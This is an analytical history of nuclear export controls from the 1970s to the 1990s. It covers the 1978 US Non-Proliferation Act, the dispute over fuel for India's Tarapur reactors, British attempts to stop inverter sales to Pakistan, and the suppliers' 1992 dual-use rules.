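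Another section listed conduct that would end US nuclear exports to a country. A country without nuclear weapons would be cut off if it exploded a nuclear device, ended IAEA safeguards or seriously violated them, or did work of direct significance for making an explosive and made no progress towards stopping. Any country, including one with nuclear weapons, would be cut off if it seriously violated its agreement with the United States, helped another country towards a bomb, or agreed to sell reprocessing technology outside an approved international arrangement. The president could waive these penalties too, subject to review by Congress. They applied only to conduct after the Act took effect, so India's 1974 test did not trigger the penalty for a nuclear explosion, even though it was largely the reason Congress wrote that penalty.

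The Act also covered dual-use goods, which the London suppliers had left out of their guidelines. It gave the president 120 days to publish procedures for controlling exports that could contribute to a nuclear explosive if the buyer diverted them from their stated purpose. The Commerce Department would run these controls after consulting the agencies that dealt with nuclear exports.

### New agreements and old ones

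The United States exports reactors and fuel under agreements for cooperation, which set the general terms of nuclear trade with each partner. The Act listed nine requirements for future agreements, including full-scope safeguards as a continuing condition of supply. Safeguards on American goods had to last as long as the partner held the goods, even if the agreement ended. The partner also had to promise not to use the goods for nuclear explosives or any military purpose, let the United States take them back after a nuclear explosion, and store plutonium only where the United States had approved. The president could exempt a partner from any of these requirements, but Congress could then reject the agreement.

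Old agreements were harder to change because the other government had already obtained its terms. Congress told the president to start renegotiating them immediately and to "vigorously seek" the new terms for goods the United States had already delivered, but the other government could refuse. Congress also let the government continue cooperating under existing agreements. Each shipment still needed a licence, however, and the new export criteria applied to licences regardless of what an older agreement promised. An agreement could therefore remain in force even when American officials could no longer approve the exports due under it.

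Congress tried to balance these demands with a promise of reliable supply. It asked the president to negotiate an international nuclear fuel authority and to propose an interim stockpile of low-enriched uranium large enough to generate 100,000 megawatt-years of electricity, or to run a hundred large reactors for about a year. To benefit, a country without nuclear weapons would have to accept full-scope safeguards, renounce nuclear explosives, and build no new enrichment or reprocessing plants of its own. The restrictions took effect on schedule, but governments never created the fuel authority, which was the main inducement to accept them.

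### What Tarapur needed from the United States

The Act soon conflicted with one of those older agreements. Tarapur, on the coast north of Bombay, had two American-built power reactors that ran on low-enriched uranium. India could fuel CIRUS from its own mines, but it had no enrichment plant that could supply Tarapur. Under a 1963 agreement that ran until 1993, India promised to use only American fuel in the two reactors, and the United States guaranteed to provide it. The uranium went first to an Indian plant at Hyderabad, which made it into fuel assemblies.

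The U.S. Senate's *The Issue of Whether to Ship Nuclear Fuel to India* (1980), the transcript of the June 1980 hearings, indicates that Tarapur was open to inspectors. Some campaign scorecards, which rate members of Congress by their votes, have described it as closed. An opinion reprinted in the transcript cites a safeguards agreement that the United States, India and the IAEA signed on 27 January 1971. Senator Charles Percy described India's commitment to safeguard the plant, and witnesses on both sides discussed the risk that a fuel cutoff would end inspections there. John Ahearne, the chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American nuclear exports, testified that "several" other Indian facilities were outside IAEA safeguards. The scorecards' error seems to come from confusing those facilities with Tarapur. Senator Abraham Ribicoff complained that India had not fully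 cooperated with international inspections, but he did not say that it had kept inspectors out of Tarapur.

The Commission had already been divided over two Tarapur shipments during the grace period. In April 1978 its members split two to two on the first, which sent the application to Carter. He approved it within three days. On 12 July the House of Representatives voted 227 to 181 against a motion to overrule him, and the Senate did not vote. In March 1979 the Commission itself approved the second shipment, by three votes to two.

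Ahearne voted with the majority that time. He credited India's government under Morarji Desai with turning away from nuclear explosives. By 1980 Indira Gandhi was prime minister again and would not rule out further "peaceful" nuclear experiments, and Ahearne changed his vote.

### Twenty months for one licence

Two more applications were now pending. India's agent, Edlow International, had filed one on 20 September 1978 and the other on 17 August 1979. Each was for 19,858.8 kg of uranium containing 487.3 kg of uranium-235, an average enrichment of about 2.5 per cent, which is far too low for a bomb.

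Under the Act, a licence application needs two favourable judgements. The State Department first consults the departments of Energy, Defense and Commerce and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, then tells the Commission whether the export would harm American security. It must do this within 60 days unless the Secretary of State allows more time. The Commission then decides independently whether the export meets the legal criteria. If it cannot find that the export meets them, it must publish its reasons and send the application to the president, so it cannot block an export on its own.

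The president may approve the export by executive order on the same grounds as for a waiver. Congress then has 60 days in session to stop it by a concurrent resolution, which both houses must pass but the president does not sign. The committees get 45 of those days to report. Debate in each house is limited to ten hours, so opponents cannot prevent a vote by talking past the deadline.

A chronology that the Commission attached to its decision traces the September 1978 application through the first part of this process:

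| Date | Step | Days since previous step |
|---|---|---|
| 20 September 1978 | Edlow files the application | – |
| 28 March 1979 | State Department recommends approval | 189 |
| 5 July 1979 | State Department answers the Commission's first questions | 99 |
| 15 August 1979 | Commission asks what India's change of leadership means | 41 |
| 7 May 1980 | State Department replies and recommends both applications | 266 |
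| 16 May 1980 | Commission sends both to the president | 9 |

The application took 604 days to reach Carter. The State Department had it for at least 455 of those days, counting only the first and last of the three periods it held the application. The department's final reply arrived 58 days after the 24-month limit.

### Whether the full-scope condition applied

The 18-month limit, counted from enactment, ended on 10 September 1979. India's agent had filed the first application almost a year before that date and the second 24 days before it, so both met the first test. Neither load had left the United States when the 24-month limit ended on 10 March 1980, so the outcome depended on the words "would occur" in the second test.

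The State Department took the phrase to refer to the shipping date the applicant had planned when it filed. India had reasonably expected both shipments to begin before 10 March 1980, so under this reading the condition did not cover them. The reading fits the grammar quite well, since "would occur" describes an event that is still in the future at the time of the application. It also keeps the second limit from being redundant, because that limit would still apply to a buyer that applied early for fuel it did not want until years later.

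The Commission's general counsel rejected it. Bickwit (1980) argued in *Application of Sections 127 and 128 of the Atomic Energy Act* that Congress had wanted exports to uninspected programmes to stop on a fixed date. The House committee had named India and South Africa as the countries the condition would affect most. Joseph Nye of the State Department had objected in 1977 to the bill's "18-month guillotine". A year later he told two committees that buyers had two years to put all their peaceful nuclear activities under safeguards if they wanted American supplies after that.

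Bickwit also tested the department's reading on a 1975 application to export highly enriched uranium to South Africa, on which the State Department had still not given its view. Under that reading, an old application could stay exempt from the condition indefinitely. If the department recommended approval five years later, the condition would not apply, because the applicant had once expected to ship before March 1980.

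Bickwit considered whether the Commission could backdate the licences to 9 March 1980, since the government had caused the delay. American law sometimes allows backdating to correct an injustice caused by an official error. He found no such error, because the government had spent those months negotiating with India over full-scope safeguards.

His answer on the delay is less satisfying than his reading of the statute. India had applied on time and could not make the State Department reply sooner, so American officials controlled whether it met the second limit, the shipping date. But if that date was irrelevant whenever American officials were slow, Congress had not set a fixed date. In March 1980 another of the Commission's legal offices, advising on a shipment to Spain, called whether the date was a deadline "an extremely close question" and narrowly favored treating it as one.

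All five commissioners agreed that the condition applied, although the formal vote on 16 May was 4–0 because Richard Kennedy was absent. They also found that the exports failed the six general criteria. Successive Indian governments had said that their promises on safeguards and reprocessing depended on continued American fuel. If the full-scope condition stopped the fuel, India might consider itself released from those promises, so the Commission could no longer rely on them.

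The commissioners agreed about the law but not about what Carter should do. Kennedy wrote that he would support an executive order. Joseph Hendrie told the senators that he would probably have voted for the export if the Act had let him consider foreign policy. Victor Gilinsky opposed sending the fuel, and Ahearne would not give an opinion outside his field.

The administration might have met less resistance at the Commission if Carter had first waived the full-scope condition. Hendrie and Ahearne said they might then have accepted India's other assurances. But the State Department believed the condition did not apply, so Carter had issued no waiver. Hendrie and Glenn thought an early waiver would have let the exports go ahead without a hearing in Congress. They appear to have been wrong, because the Act requires the same 60-day congressional review for the first fuel licence issued under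 such a waiver.

### The plutonium already at Tarapur

The main argument for sending the fuel concerned fuel the United States had already sent. According to Gilinsky's written opinion, India held about 200 tons of used American fuel containing more than a ton of plutonium. That equals at least 113 of the IAEA's significant quantities, and CIRUS would have taken about a century to produce as much. Power-reactor plutonium is less suited to weapons, but the amount was still alarming.

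India had agreed not to reprocess this fuel without American consent. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, argued in the Washington Post that a cutoff would give India grounds to disregard such restraints. India could call the refusal a breach of the 1963 agreement, separate the plutonium and perhaps use some of it in explosives. Percy raised the same fear at the hearings. Hendrie also expected more pressure to reprocess, but he thought India would use the plutonium as reactor fuel.

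Gilinsky accepted that the danger was real but thought the argument would justify supply until 1993 whatever India did, even if it exploded a second device. Each shipment would leave more plutonium in India, making it more frightening to refuse the next. If Washington was worried about a hundred bombs' worth, he told the U.S. Senate hearing, it would be twice as worried about two hundred. Henry Rowen, a professor of public management at Stanford University, called the used fuel "a kind of hostage" and pointed out that, in any case, India claimed it would be free to do as it liked with the plutonium once the agreement expired.

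Their objection is persuasive about the long run but weaker on the 1980 decision. Stopping the fuel would not remove the plutonium already in India, and inspectors at Tarapur could at least report if India took it. Continued supply extended inspections by at most thirteen years, during which Washington could look for something better.

Opponents answered that Carter had more time than he claimed. The Commission's staff had calculated in 1979 that fuel already in India or on its way would keep one reactor going until December 1982 and the other until May 1983. Each new load would add about 15 months. The staff worked this out from the number of assemblies that India replaced at each refuelling, recently about 60, with 140 kg of uranium in each:

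Each refuelling takes 8,400 kg (60 × 140 kg), so 19,859 kg is enough for about 2.4 refuellings, or one for each reactor with some left over.

The State Department based its shipping dates on when the Hyderabad fuel plant would run short of uranium, which was much earlier than the reactors would. On that basis, the first load had to leave by air in August 1980 and the second around September 1981. The staff estimated that the first load could wait another 18 months if the only aim was to keep the reactors running. The 1963 agreement did not settle which measure to use. It limited India's stock to what the parties thought necessary for the "efficient and continuous operation" of Tarapur, and efficient operation might or might not include a steady supply to the Hyderabad plant.

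Glenn would have preferred to wait for the NPT review conference that August and for a study of the Act due the following March. He also asked whether Carter could send the first load and hold back the second. Hendrie thought sending one load would make it hard for India to claim the United States was not supplying fuel.

The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 made the administration more eager to keep India's goodwill. Percy noted that Gandhi's government had at first almost excused the invasion but now wanted Soviet troops to leave promptly. He feared that refusing the fuel would harm relations at a bad time. Senator Alan Cranston replied that India would base its policy towards Moscow on larger concerns than a fuel contract, and he thought approving the fuel would make it harder to press Pakistan to stop its own weapons programme. Percy had heard no such reaction from Pakistan,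 and Cranston admitted that he had not spoken to its officials.

### India's contract and the American reply

India based its legal case on the 1963 agreement, in which the United States guaranteed fuel for Tarapur until 1993 and India agreed to buy from nobody else and to accept inspectors there. The agreement did not require India to open its other reactors to inspection. India argued that the guarantee was worth very little if Congress could add that condition fifteen years later. This argument follows the general principle that a state cannot normally use its own domestic law to excuse breaking an international agreement.

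Gilinsky and another commissioner, Peter Bradford, had already set out the American answer in their 1979 dissent, which the Commission circulated with Bickwit's memorandum. They relied on the sales contract of 17 May 1966, which put the fuel guarantee into practice. In it, India had agreed to comply with American law, including later changes in law or policy on the "ownership and supply" of nuclear material. A 1971 amendment also made the buyer responsible for obtaining every necessary permit or licence. They argued that India would be failing to comply with the contract if it did not meet the full-scope condition, and that the United States would not have to supply fuel until it did.

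The clause considerably strengthens the American case, because India had accepted in writing that the rules of supply could change. But it appears in a contract for carrying out the agreement, and India could argue that such a contract was meant to regulate deliveries and could not cancel the promise to make them. The full-scope condition also went far beyond the handling of American uranium, since it would have required India to admit inspectors to plants unconnected to Tarapur. Without a ruling from a court or arbitrator, neither side could prove its reading correct.

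Cranston argued instead that India had broken its word first, by using American heavy water to make the plutonium for the 1974 device. Rowen recalled that the State Department had initially supported India's claim that everything in the device was Indian. By 1980 senators and commissioners treated the use of American heavy water as settled, but whether it had broken the heavy-water contract was still in dispute. That contract was separate from the Tarapur agreement, and nobody at the hearings accused India of misusing the Tarapur fuel.

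The United States had better grounds for withholding fuel than for assuming that India would still be bound by safeguards if it did. The United States had promised to supply fuel and India had promised to buy only American fuel, and the two governments had not clearly separated India's safeguards obligations from that exchange. The Non-Proliferation Act required new American agreements to keep safeguards in force even after supply ended, as Canada's 1978 agreement with Euratom did, but India had no reason to add that term to its existing agreement.

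### Carter's order and the votes in Congress

On 19 June 1980, the second day of the hearings, Carter signed an executive order approving the exports. The order covered the two fuel loads and five applications for replacement parts, which the Commission had also sent him.

On 18 September the House voted 298 to 98 to stop the fuel, a striking change from its 1978 vote. On 24 September the Senate rejected the resolution by 48 to 46. Because the Act required both houses to object, the exports could go ahead. If two of the senators who voted against the resolution had supported it, the fuel would have been blocked.

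The Act's first use after the grace period therefore ended in an exception for India, whose 1974 test had done most to inspire it. Ribicoff had warned that other countries would ask for the same treatment. Glenn had said that if Carter went ahead, Congress should consider rewriting the Act and admitting that Washington now decided case by case.

Congress later lost much of the power to block waivers that it had nearly used in 1980. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled, in an immigration case, that Congress cannot overturn an executive decision by a resolution that never goes to the president. To block a waiver under the section of the U.S. Code on conduct that ends exports, Congress must now enact a joint resolution, which the president can veto. The section on full-scope safeguards still refers to a concurrent resolution, which does not go to the president and so could not bind the president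 after the ruling. Congress would therefore probably need a two-thirds vote in both houses to stop a waiver today. In 1980 the House reached two-thirds, but the Senate did not reach even a simple majority.

### French fuel for Tarapur

The 1980 order covered two loads of fuel, and Tarapur would need more for as long as it ran. Carter's successor, Ronald Reagan, could ask for repeated exceptions, or let the supply lapse and see whether India carried out its threat. When Gandhi visited Washington in July 1982, the two governments agreed instead that France would replace the United States as the fuel supplier, and that the 1963 agreement and IAEA inspections at Tarapur would continue. France and India settled their own terms that November.

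Neither French law nor the London guidelines imposed the American condition, so France could sell India fuel that the United States could not. In his May 1980 opinion, Kennedy had warned that strict American terms might drive buyers to other suppliers. In this case the United States itself helped arrange the switch to France, because it cared more about keeping inspectors at Tarapur than about punishing India for keeping them out of other plants.

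India gave up very little. It continued to run uninspected reactors, and the arrangement did not settle whether it could reprocess the used American fuel. But the cutoff did not lead to the outcome Bundy had feared. India kept Tarapur under safeguards, which suggests it valued a working power station more than the plutonium in the storage pool. This is weak evidence about what India would have done without any supplier, because France took over the supply before that could be tested.

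### The review of 1981

The Act required the president to assess every year whether any of its policies had been "counterproductive". It also required the Comptroller General, head of the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditing arm, to study the Act's effects after three years. The office published its review, *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 Should Be Selectively Modified*, in May 1981. The auditors thus recommended changing parts of the Act and did not call for its repeal.

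They had only a short record to judge, since the full-scope condition had been in force for just 14 months, and Carter had already made an exception to it for India. Some partners, including Australia and Canada, had accepted the new terms, but Washington was not worried about either country's intentions. Euratom was still trading under its yearly exemption.

Kennedy already thought one part of the Act needed changing. In views circulated with Bickwit's memorandum, he wrote that a foreign government could hardly understand a process in which an independent commission might refuse what the Secretary of State had recommended, the president might overrule the commission, and Congress might then overrule the president. He thought this made the United States look unreliable, which defeated one of the Act's purposes. Defenders of the process could answer that it had forced the government to explain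 the exception in public.

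## What the rules left uncontrolled in Pakistan and Iraq

The rules that suppliers wrote after 1974 mostly covered India's route to a bomb, through an imported reactor and its plutonium. They gave suppliers much less control over a government that enriched uranium in a plant assembled from ordinary industrial goods. Pakistan tried both routes. Foreign governments blocked the plutonium route, but Pakistan had working centrifuges by 1978, according to Stewart.

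### The French reprocessing plant

France had agreed to sell Pakistan a reprocessing plant at Chashma, in Punjab, and the London guidelines allowed the sale. IAEA inspectors would have had access, and French officials pointed out to the other suppliers that they had tightened the plant's safeguards considerably. But Pakistan could still have used the plant to separate plutonium quickly if it ever expelled the inspectors, so the United States pressed France to withdraw from the sale.

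Stewart writes that France told Pakistan in March 1977 that it would cancel the deal. American cables in the Wilson Center's *U.S. and British Combined to Delay Pakistani Nuclear Weapons Program in 1978-1981* treat the cancellation as recent in September 1978. Two French engineers were still at the site that November. France probably withdrew in stages, which would explain the different dates.

France also avoided announcing the decision. Carter's officials wanted to resume aid to Pakistan, but they needed a clear French statement that the contract was dead to persuade Congress. André Jacomet, a senior French adviser on non-proliferation, refused to provide one because the Gaullist opposition would attack the government for giving up business. Pakistan's military ruler, General Zia ul-Haq, blamed American pressure and told the US ambassador that relations were at their "lowest ebb".

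Pakistan then tried to finish the plant alone, starting from what one later account called the "empty shell" the French had left. On 4 November 1978 the United States asked a dozen governments to keep sensitive technology from Pakistan. Reprocessing equipment was on the trigger list, so suppliers had already agreed on grounds for attaching conditions to a sale. The plant remained an empty shell for decades.

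### Why the trigger list missed centrifuges

Pakistan's enrichment programme began with knowledge that no government had agreed to export. A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist working in the Netherlands, passed on centrifuge designs belonging to URENCO, a British, Dutch and West German enrichment company. Stewart dates this to 1974 and says Khan returned to Pakistan in 1975 to run the programme. The London list covered centrifuge know-how, but export controls work only when someone applies for a licence, and Khan did not. Because the URENCO governments had not knowingly supplied Pakistan, they had no promise to hold it to, as Canada had with India over CIRUS.

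Khan's programme still needed foreign equipment, but Pakistan mostly bought dual-use goods, which were not on the trigger list. The suppliers had known about this gap since they drew up the list in 1975. They left standard industrial items off it partly because those items also had ordinary uses, according to the summary of a British telegram, *Pages 41-42 from FCO 37/2114* (2023).

Britain had helped to keep controls narrow. *Pages 22-28 from FCO 96991* (2023) records that British officials in the Zangger Committee had worked for the shortest possible list of readily identifiable items, and that the committee left out even reactors' main coolant pumps. The officials had a practical reason. Customs officers can recognise a reactor vessel, but a motor looks the same whoever has ordered it. A reprocessing operation alone involves thousands of items, one official noted in a letter described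 in *Page 8 from FCO 96991* (2023), and a country set on deceit could vary its specifications.

### The British inverter case

An inverter controls a motor's speed by adjusting the frequency of the electric current supplied to it. Factories use inverters in many kinds of machinery, and a centrifuge plant needs them too. In the mid-1970s Pakistan asked Emerson, an American-owned manufacturer in Britain, about buying some.

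British officials usually dated their first knowledge of this to 1976, but *Pages 185-186 from FCO 96/1077* (2023) describes a letter that cites an internal minute of 4 September 1975 on the inquiry. That October, Dutch officials mentioned the inquiry on the sidelines of a URENCO security meeting, and neither they nor the West Germans proposed any further action. The inverter model was unclassified, so nobody had reason to suspect a leak of secrets. Inverters also had many ordinary uses, and governments did not yet regard Pakistan as a "sensitive" country. Each reason was sensible, but together they led the three governments whose technology Khan had taken not to act on an early sign of his programme.

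By 1976 Britain suspected that the inverters were for a centrifuge plant. It did not try to stop the sale because it could find no legal power to do so, according to a British paper attached to Locke (1978), *UK Inquiry on Exports of Inverters to Pakistan*. British law at the time did not control even equipment specially designed for centrifuges, as the energy secretary, Tony Benn, later told parliament (Hansard, *HC Deb 21 July 1978 vol 954 cc454-5W*, 1978). The government closed that gap by bringing its export order into line with the suppliers' trigger list, but ordinary inverters remained uncontrolled.

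In March 1978 Britain learned that Pakistan wanted more inverters. This time officials thought they could amend the regulations before the goods left, and they asked Washington whether the trigger list already covered inverters. Allen Locke of the State Department agreed that they might fall within the spirit of the list if not its letter, and said that the United States had no information about centrifuge work in Pakistan.

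The government did not impose the control until 9 November, more than seven months later. By then a third of the order had gone to Pakistan, according to the Labour MP Frank Allaun in Hansard's *HC Deb 11 July 1979 vol 970 c200W* (1979). He had earlier received an assurance that a consignment that left the port of Tilbury in August 1978 had nothing to do with nuclear weapons. A minister in the next government said he could not account for it.

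### The argument over trade

Officials spent part of those months arguing about whether a control was worth having. *Page 159 from FCO 372113* (2023) summarises a letter from one objector, who pointed out that licensing officers would need to find out why every foreign buyer wanted an inverter. The objector also argued that British companies might have to break contracts, and that a control might delay Pakistan only a little because several other countries made inverters.

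The Foreign Office largely accepted the last point. According to *Pages 75-80 from FCO 372113* (2023), it believed that Pakistan already had the technology to make its own inverters and that delay might be the best result available. The two sides therefore disagreed more about the value of a delay than about what a control would achieve. The trade department had to weigh the delay against lost exports, while the Foreign Office hoped to use the time for diplomacy.

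Edmund Dell, the trade secretary, gave way in October 1978. In a letter to the foreign secretary, David Owen, which Stewart quotes, he said his doubts were as strong as before but he saw no other workable way to stop the export. He assumed that Britain would refuse a licence only if the inverters could work with centrifuges and the buyer would probably use them that way. He also thought it essential to persuade other suppliers to follow. According to *Pages 99-105 from FCO 372113* (2023), British officials wanted other suppliers to do so both to keep the inverters from Pakistan and to stop a foreign competitor from taking Emerson's order.

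Ministers decided to require a licence and then refuse it. They preferred to present the measure to Pakistan as a general control and not reveal their specific suspicions, according to *Pages 59-62 from FCO 372113* (2023).

### Asking suppliers one by one

Britain approached five countries whose firms it believed made inverters and six more whose firms might. It did not approach the countries that could make them if they wished, which included the Soviet Union, India and Pakistan itself. According to Stewart, Britain avoided a formal approach through the suppliers' group because France preferred informal contacts and because Britain did not want to give Moscow, a member of the group, an opportunity to draw Pakistan closer.

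The replies were mostly encouraging, but they did not always lead to controls. Japan said it could not then control the export, according to *Pages 13-15 from FCO 37 /2114* (2023). British diplomats suspected that Sweden wanted more specific information first. When the Americans made their parallel approach, a West German diplomat assured them that his country's controls were "more than adequate", although Pakistan had already bought a good deal there. He also worried about headlines announcing a nuclear boycott of Pakistan.

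In August 1979, one British minister complained in a letter to another that only the United States had widely followed Britain's earlier controls on centrifuge-related goods. According to *Pages 35-36 from FCO 96959* (2023), the minister was reluctant to restrict other goods in general industrial use, but might reconsider if other major suppliers joined. Dell had made much the same point a year earlier. Britain's willingness to control more goods depended partly on its competitors, and the main suppliers had no regular meeting at which they could commit themselves together.

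The United States kept asking governments to stop particular sales to Pakistan. By August 1981 it had sent about 300 diplomatic notes, or roughly nine a month. It needed a series of them to persuade West Germany to halt exports of inverters.

Britain eventually tried working through the Zangger Committee, in 1981 according to Stewart. A British official explained in a letter, summarised in *Pages 34-35 from FCO 96_1386* (2023), that the committee met regularly in Vienna and would attract less publicity than a revived suppliers' group. Its role was to interpret an NPT clause about goods designed for nuclear use, so it could list centrifuge components more precisely but could not easily add ordinary industrial equipment. Switzerland, Italy, Belgium and Japan had doubts about stretching the treaty even that far, according to *Pages 38-39 from FCO 151_47* (2023). Letters published by the IAEA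 show that the committee had amended its list four times by September 1990. Governments still controlled dual-use goods in different ways or not at all.

### Iraq's secret programme

Iraq had joined the NPT in 1969, and IAEA inspectors regularly checked the reactors and fuel it had declared under its full-scope safeguards. In April 1991, after Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered it to open its nuclear sites, and inspectors with much wider powers than usual began work in May. Over the following months they uncovered a large enrichment programme that Iraq had hidden for years.

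Stewart writes that Iraq had acquired foreign goods in much the same way as Pakistan. But Pakistan was outside the NPT and ran plants closed to inspectors, which gave suppliers some reason for caution. Iraq belonged to the treaty, so a licensing officer who checked its status would have found nothing wrong. To stop a sale, the officer needed the power to control exports of ordinary machines and a reason to doubt the buyer's stated purpose.

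### The dual-use rules of 1992

The suppliers' group met again in The Hague on 5–7 March 1991. Stewart considers Iraq's secret programme the main reason, but the group met two months before inspectors began searching Iraq, and he cites a British file from early January on the group's membership. Carlton Thorne, the American who chaired the working group on dual-use goods, credited the war with winning enough support for an early agreement, but denied that it had suddenly revealed the problem. His account fits the dates better. Western governments had another reason to act, because COCOM was dropping some nuclear-related goods from its own list as the Cold War ended.

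France resisted the American plan. It preferred a separate system in which each country controlled these goods nationally, and one diplomat thought the best the others could hope for was a list with only an indirect link to the suppliers' group and no formal arrangements for consultation (*Pages 229-230 from FCO 177-101* (2023)). The final agreement went further. Thorne's working group needed only four meetings, the last at Interlaken in Switzerland, to settle draft guidelines, a list of goods and a memorandum on how to run the system (*Pages 43-44 from FCO 177-695* (2023)). The suppliers adopted them in Warsaw in April 1992, at the meeting where they also made full-scope safeguards a condition of supply.

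Under the trigger list, a supplier selling a reactor can require the buyer to admit inspectors, but a supplier cannot reasonably demand IAEA safeguards at every factory that buys a machine tool. The dual-use rules therefore require the supplier to judge the buyer. The supplier asks what the goods are for and where they will be used. It should refuse the sale if they are meant for a nuclear explosive or an uninspected nuclear plant, or if the risk of diversion to either is unacceptable. This applies to buyers in NPT member states too, so Iraq's membership would no longer have been enough to qualify it for a sale.

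A supplier that refuses a licence for these reasons sends the other members a denial notice, and they should consult that supplier before approving essentially the same sale. Suppose there are seven suppliers and each recognises a disguised order only one time in five. Without notices, a buyer that is refused can try the next country, and all seven will refuse only about once in 78,000 attempts (0.2⁷). If notices lead every supplier to follow the first refusal, the buyer succeeds only when the first supplier it asks fails to recognise the order. The buyer still has an 80 per cent chance of getting one item, but a programme that needs ten different items has only an 11 per cent chance (0.8¹⁰) of getting them all without a refusal.

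Real suppliers will do worse than this, because a member can consult and then sell anyway. The notices also have to arrive in time, and Stewart writes that early delays in circulating them led members to plan a computerised system. A notice reveals who is trying to buy what, so the suppliers needed to trust one another with the information. They gave existing participants the power to keep out governments they considered undesirable.

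### Whether more meetings would have helped

Stewart argues that if the group had kept meeting, even without agreeing on full-scope safeguards, it would probably have become a key forum for coordinating controls on the dual-use goods that Pakistan and Iraq wanted. Good evidence supports this. In March 1978 Locke noted that inverters fell under an item on "gray area" goods that the United States had already proposed for the group's agenda. The British ministerial letter of 1979 suggests that a joint commitment could have overcome some of the resistance in London. When the suppliers took up dual-use controls in 1991, they agreed on a text within a year.

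The dates weaken the argument as it applies to the first part of the inverter case. Britain's ban of November 1978 came 38 months after the minute of September 1975, and the suppliers' group was active for the first 24 of those months. The suppliers met five more times after the Dutch mentioned Pakistan's inquiry in October 1975. Stewart himself says that they never seriously discussed controls on dual-use goods. A lack of meetings does not explain why Britain had no law to stop the sale in those years, or why its partners in URENCO saw no need to stop it.

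If the group had kept meeting after 1977, it would still have needed unanimity. France objected to a formal dual-use system even in 1991, when it had already decided to accept full-scope safeguards, and it would hardly have been more willing in 1979. West Germany thought its controls were good enough. Britain did not want to discuss Pakistan in front of the Soviet Union. Regular meetings could also produce fairly little, as the Zangger Committee's did, although that committee had a narrower remit and did not include France.

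Stewart's claim is more convincing if it means that meetings would have spread particular controls faster once one government had adopted them. Japan was considering international cooperation, and a common decision might have helped its officials get the legal power they lacked. Sweden could have put its questions to Britain and the United States together. The group is much less likely to have agreed on anything like the full list of 1992.

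Even that help would have come late in Pakistan's case. In December 1978, a month after the British ban, the CIA warned that Pakistan might still succeed in acquiring the main components it lacked. Iraq did most of its buying for enrichment later in the 1980s, so earlier controls would have had a better chance of obstructing it.

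## Whether the tighter rules slowed the spread of nuclear weapons

British officials who argued over inverters in 1978 disagreed mainly about how much a delay was worth. Any verdict on the rules of the 1970s likewise depends on how one values the different results suppliers could hope for. A rule might slow a weapons programme, make it more expensive, persuade a government to abandon it, or deter another government from starting one.

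A delay is most useful if something changes in the meantime, such as the government, and least useful if the buyer spends the time learning to make what it can no longer import. Petrovics (2021) warns in *The Right Tool* that researchers who study only whether a policy succeeded or failed overlook such "perverse and potentially dangerous reactions".

### India after the cutoffs

The tighter rules mainly harmed India's electricity programme. The Rajasthan 2 reactor started about six years late, and India had to find another source of heavy water, which Canadian-type reactors need in large quantities before they can run. Its own heavy-water plants were behind schedule, so it turned to the Soviet Union, which sold India the water but insisted on IAEA safeguards at the reactors that used it. France took over the fuel supply for Tarapur in 1982.

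Indian engineers meanwhile kept building the type of reactor that Canada had taught them to build. Many of India's reactors use Canadian technology and designs (Cirincione 2006, *Oh Canada!*). At the end of 2000 India had 14 power reactors, 12 of them of this type. The 14 reactors had a total capacity of about 2,700 megawatts, while planners had once hoped for 10,000 by that year. The cutoffs explain only part of the gap, since India was also short of money and had trouble with its own heavy-water plants.

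The weapons programme suffered much less. In 1985 India started up Dhruva, a 100-megawatt research reactor next to CIRUS. Indian engineers had designed and built it, and no foreign inspector had a right to enter. Mechanical problems kept it from full power until 1988. The formula used earlier for CIRUS gives its output:

100 MW × 365 days × 0.70 × 0.9 g ≈ 23,000 g, or 23 kg of plutonium a year.

Together CIRUS and Dhruva could make about 32 kg of plutonium a year, three and a half times what CIRUS made alone. The rules had therefore slowed India's civil programme while its capacity to make plutonium for weapons grew. This happened because Dhruva needs only some 23 tonnes of natural uranium a year, whereas a growing fleet of power reactors needs hundreds. By the mid-2000s India was running its power reactors below capacity because it did not have enough uranium.

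### Why India waited 24 years

India did not test again until May 1998, when it exploded five devices over three days and called them weapons. The export rules did not cause this long gap by leaving India short of plutonium, because India could have tested again in almost any year. American analysts thought it had separated enough plutonium for several devices even before 1974, and CIRUS alone would have made more than 200 kg between the two rounds of tests.

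India's prime ministers chose not to test again until 1998. Morarji Desai opposed further explosions. Indira Gandhi, by most accounts, approved a test in the early 1980s and quickly changed her mind. In December 1995 American satellites detected preparations at the test site, and P. V. Narasimha Rao's government dropped them after the United States objected. Atal Bihari Vajpayee's party had promised in its election manifesto to give India nuclear weapons, and he ordered the 1998 tests within two months of taking office.

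Foreign pressure clearly mattered in 1995. But by then it worked mainly through loans, aid and relations with Washington, because India had already lost most of its nuclear trade and suppliers had little left to threaten to cut off.

India's restraint was also less unusual than it looks, because states that learn to make weapons material have usually delayed building weapons or decided against them, according to Volpe's *Proliferation Persuasion* (2015). The Arms Control Association's *July/August 2024 Books of Note* (2024) reports that the political scientist Lisa Langdon Koch, in *Nuclear Decisions* (2023), explains such halting progress partly by how governments organise the work, including how much freedom they give their nuclear agencies and how far they involve the military. In India, civilian scientists ran the programme and answered to the prime minister, whose doubts alone could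 delay a test for years.

### Italy and Japan join the treaty

The best evidence that tighter supply changed a government's policy comes from countries that had not diverted any nuclear supplies. O'Mahoney (2020) used diplomatic records in *The smiling Buddha effect* to find out why Italy, Japan and South Korea ratified the NPT in 1975 and 1976 after years of delay.

India's test at first made Italy and Japan less likely to ratify the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Italian officials who disliked the treaty used the explosion as a reason to wait, and one collection of essays included a call for an Italian bomb. In June 1974 the Japanese prime minister, Kakuei Tanaka, said that ratification was "under serious reconsideration".

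The test also changed American policy. In 1969 President Nixon had ordered his officials not to press other countries to join the treaty. In August 1974 Fred Iklé, the arms control director, proposed concentrating on Italy and Japan, which he thought were close to a decision. The idea was that they might join if nuclear deliveries depended on membership.

When Trudeau visited Rome in March 1975, the Italians asked for natural uranium. The Canadians said openly that they would consider the request seriously only after Italy had ratified both the treaty and its safeguards agreement. Iklé had already warned an Italian diplomat that Congress might make nuclear cooperation and credit harder to obtain. Italy wanted American loans for four nuclear power stations, which the oil crisis had made more urgent.

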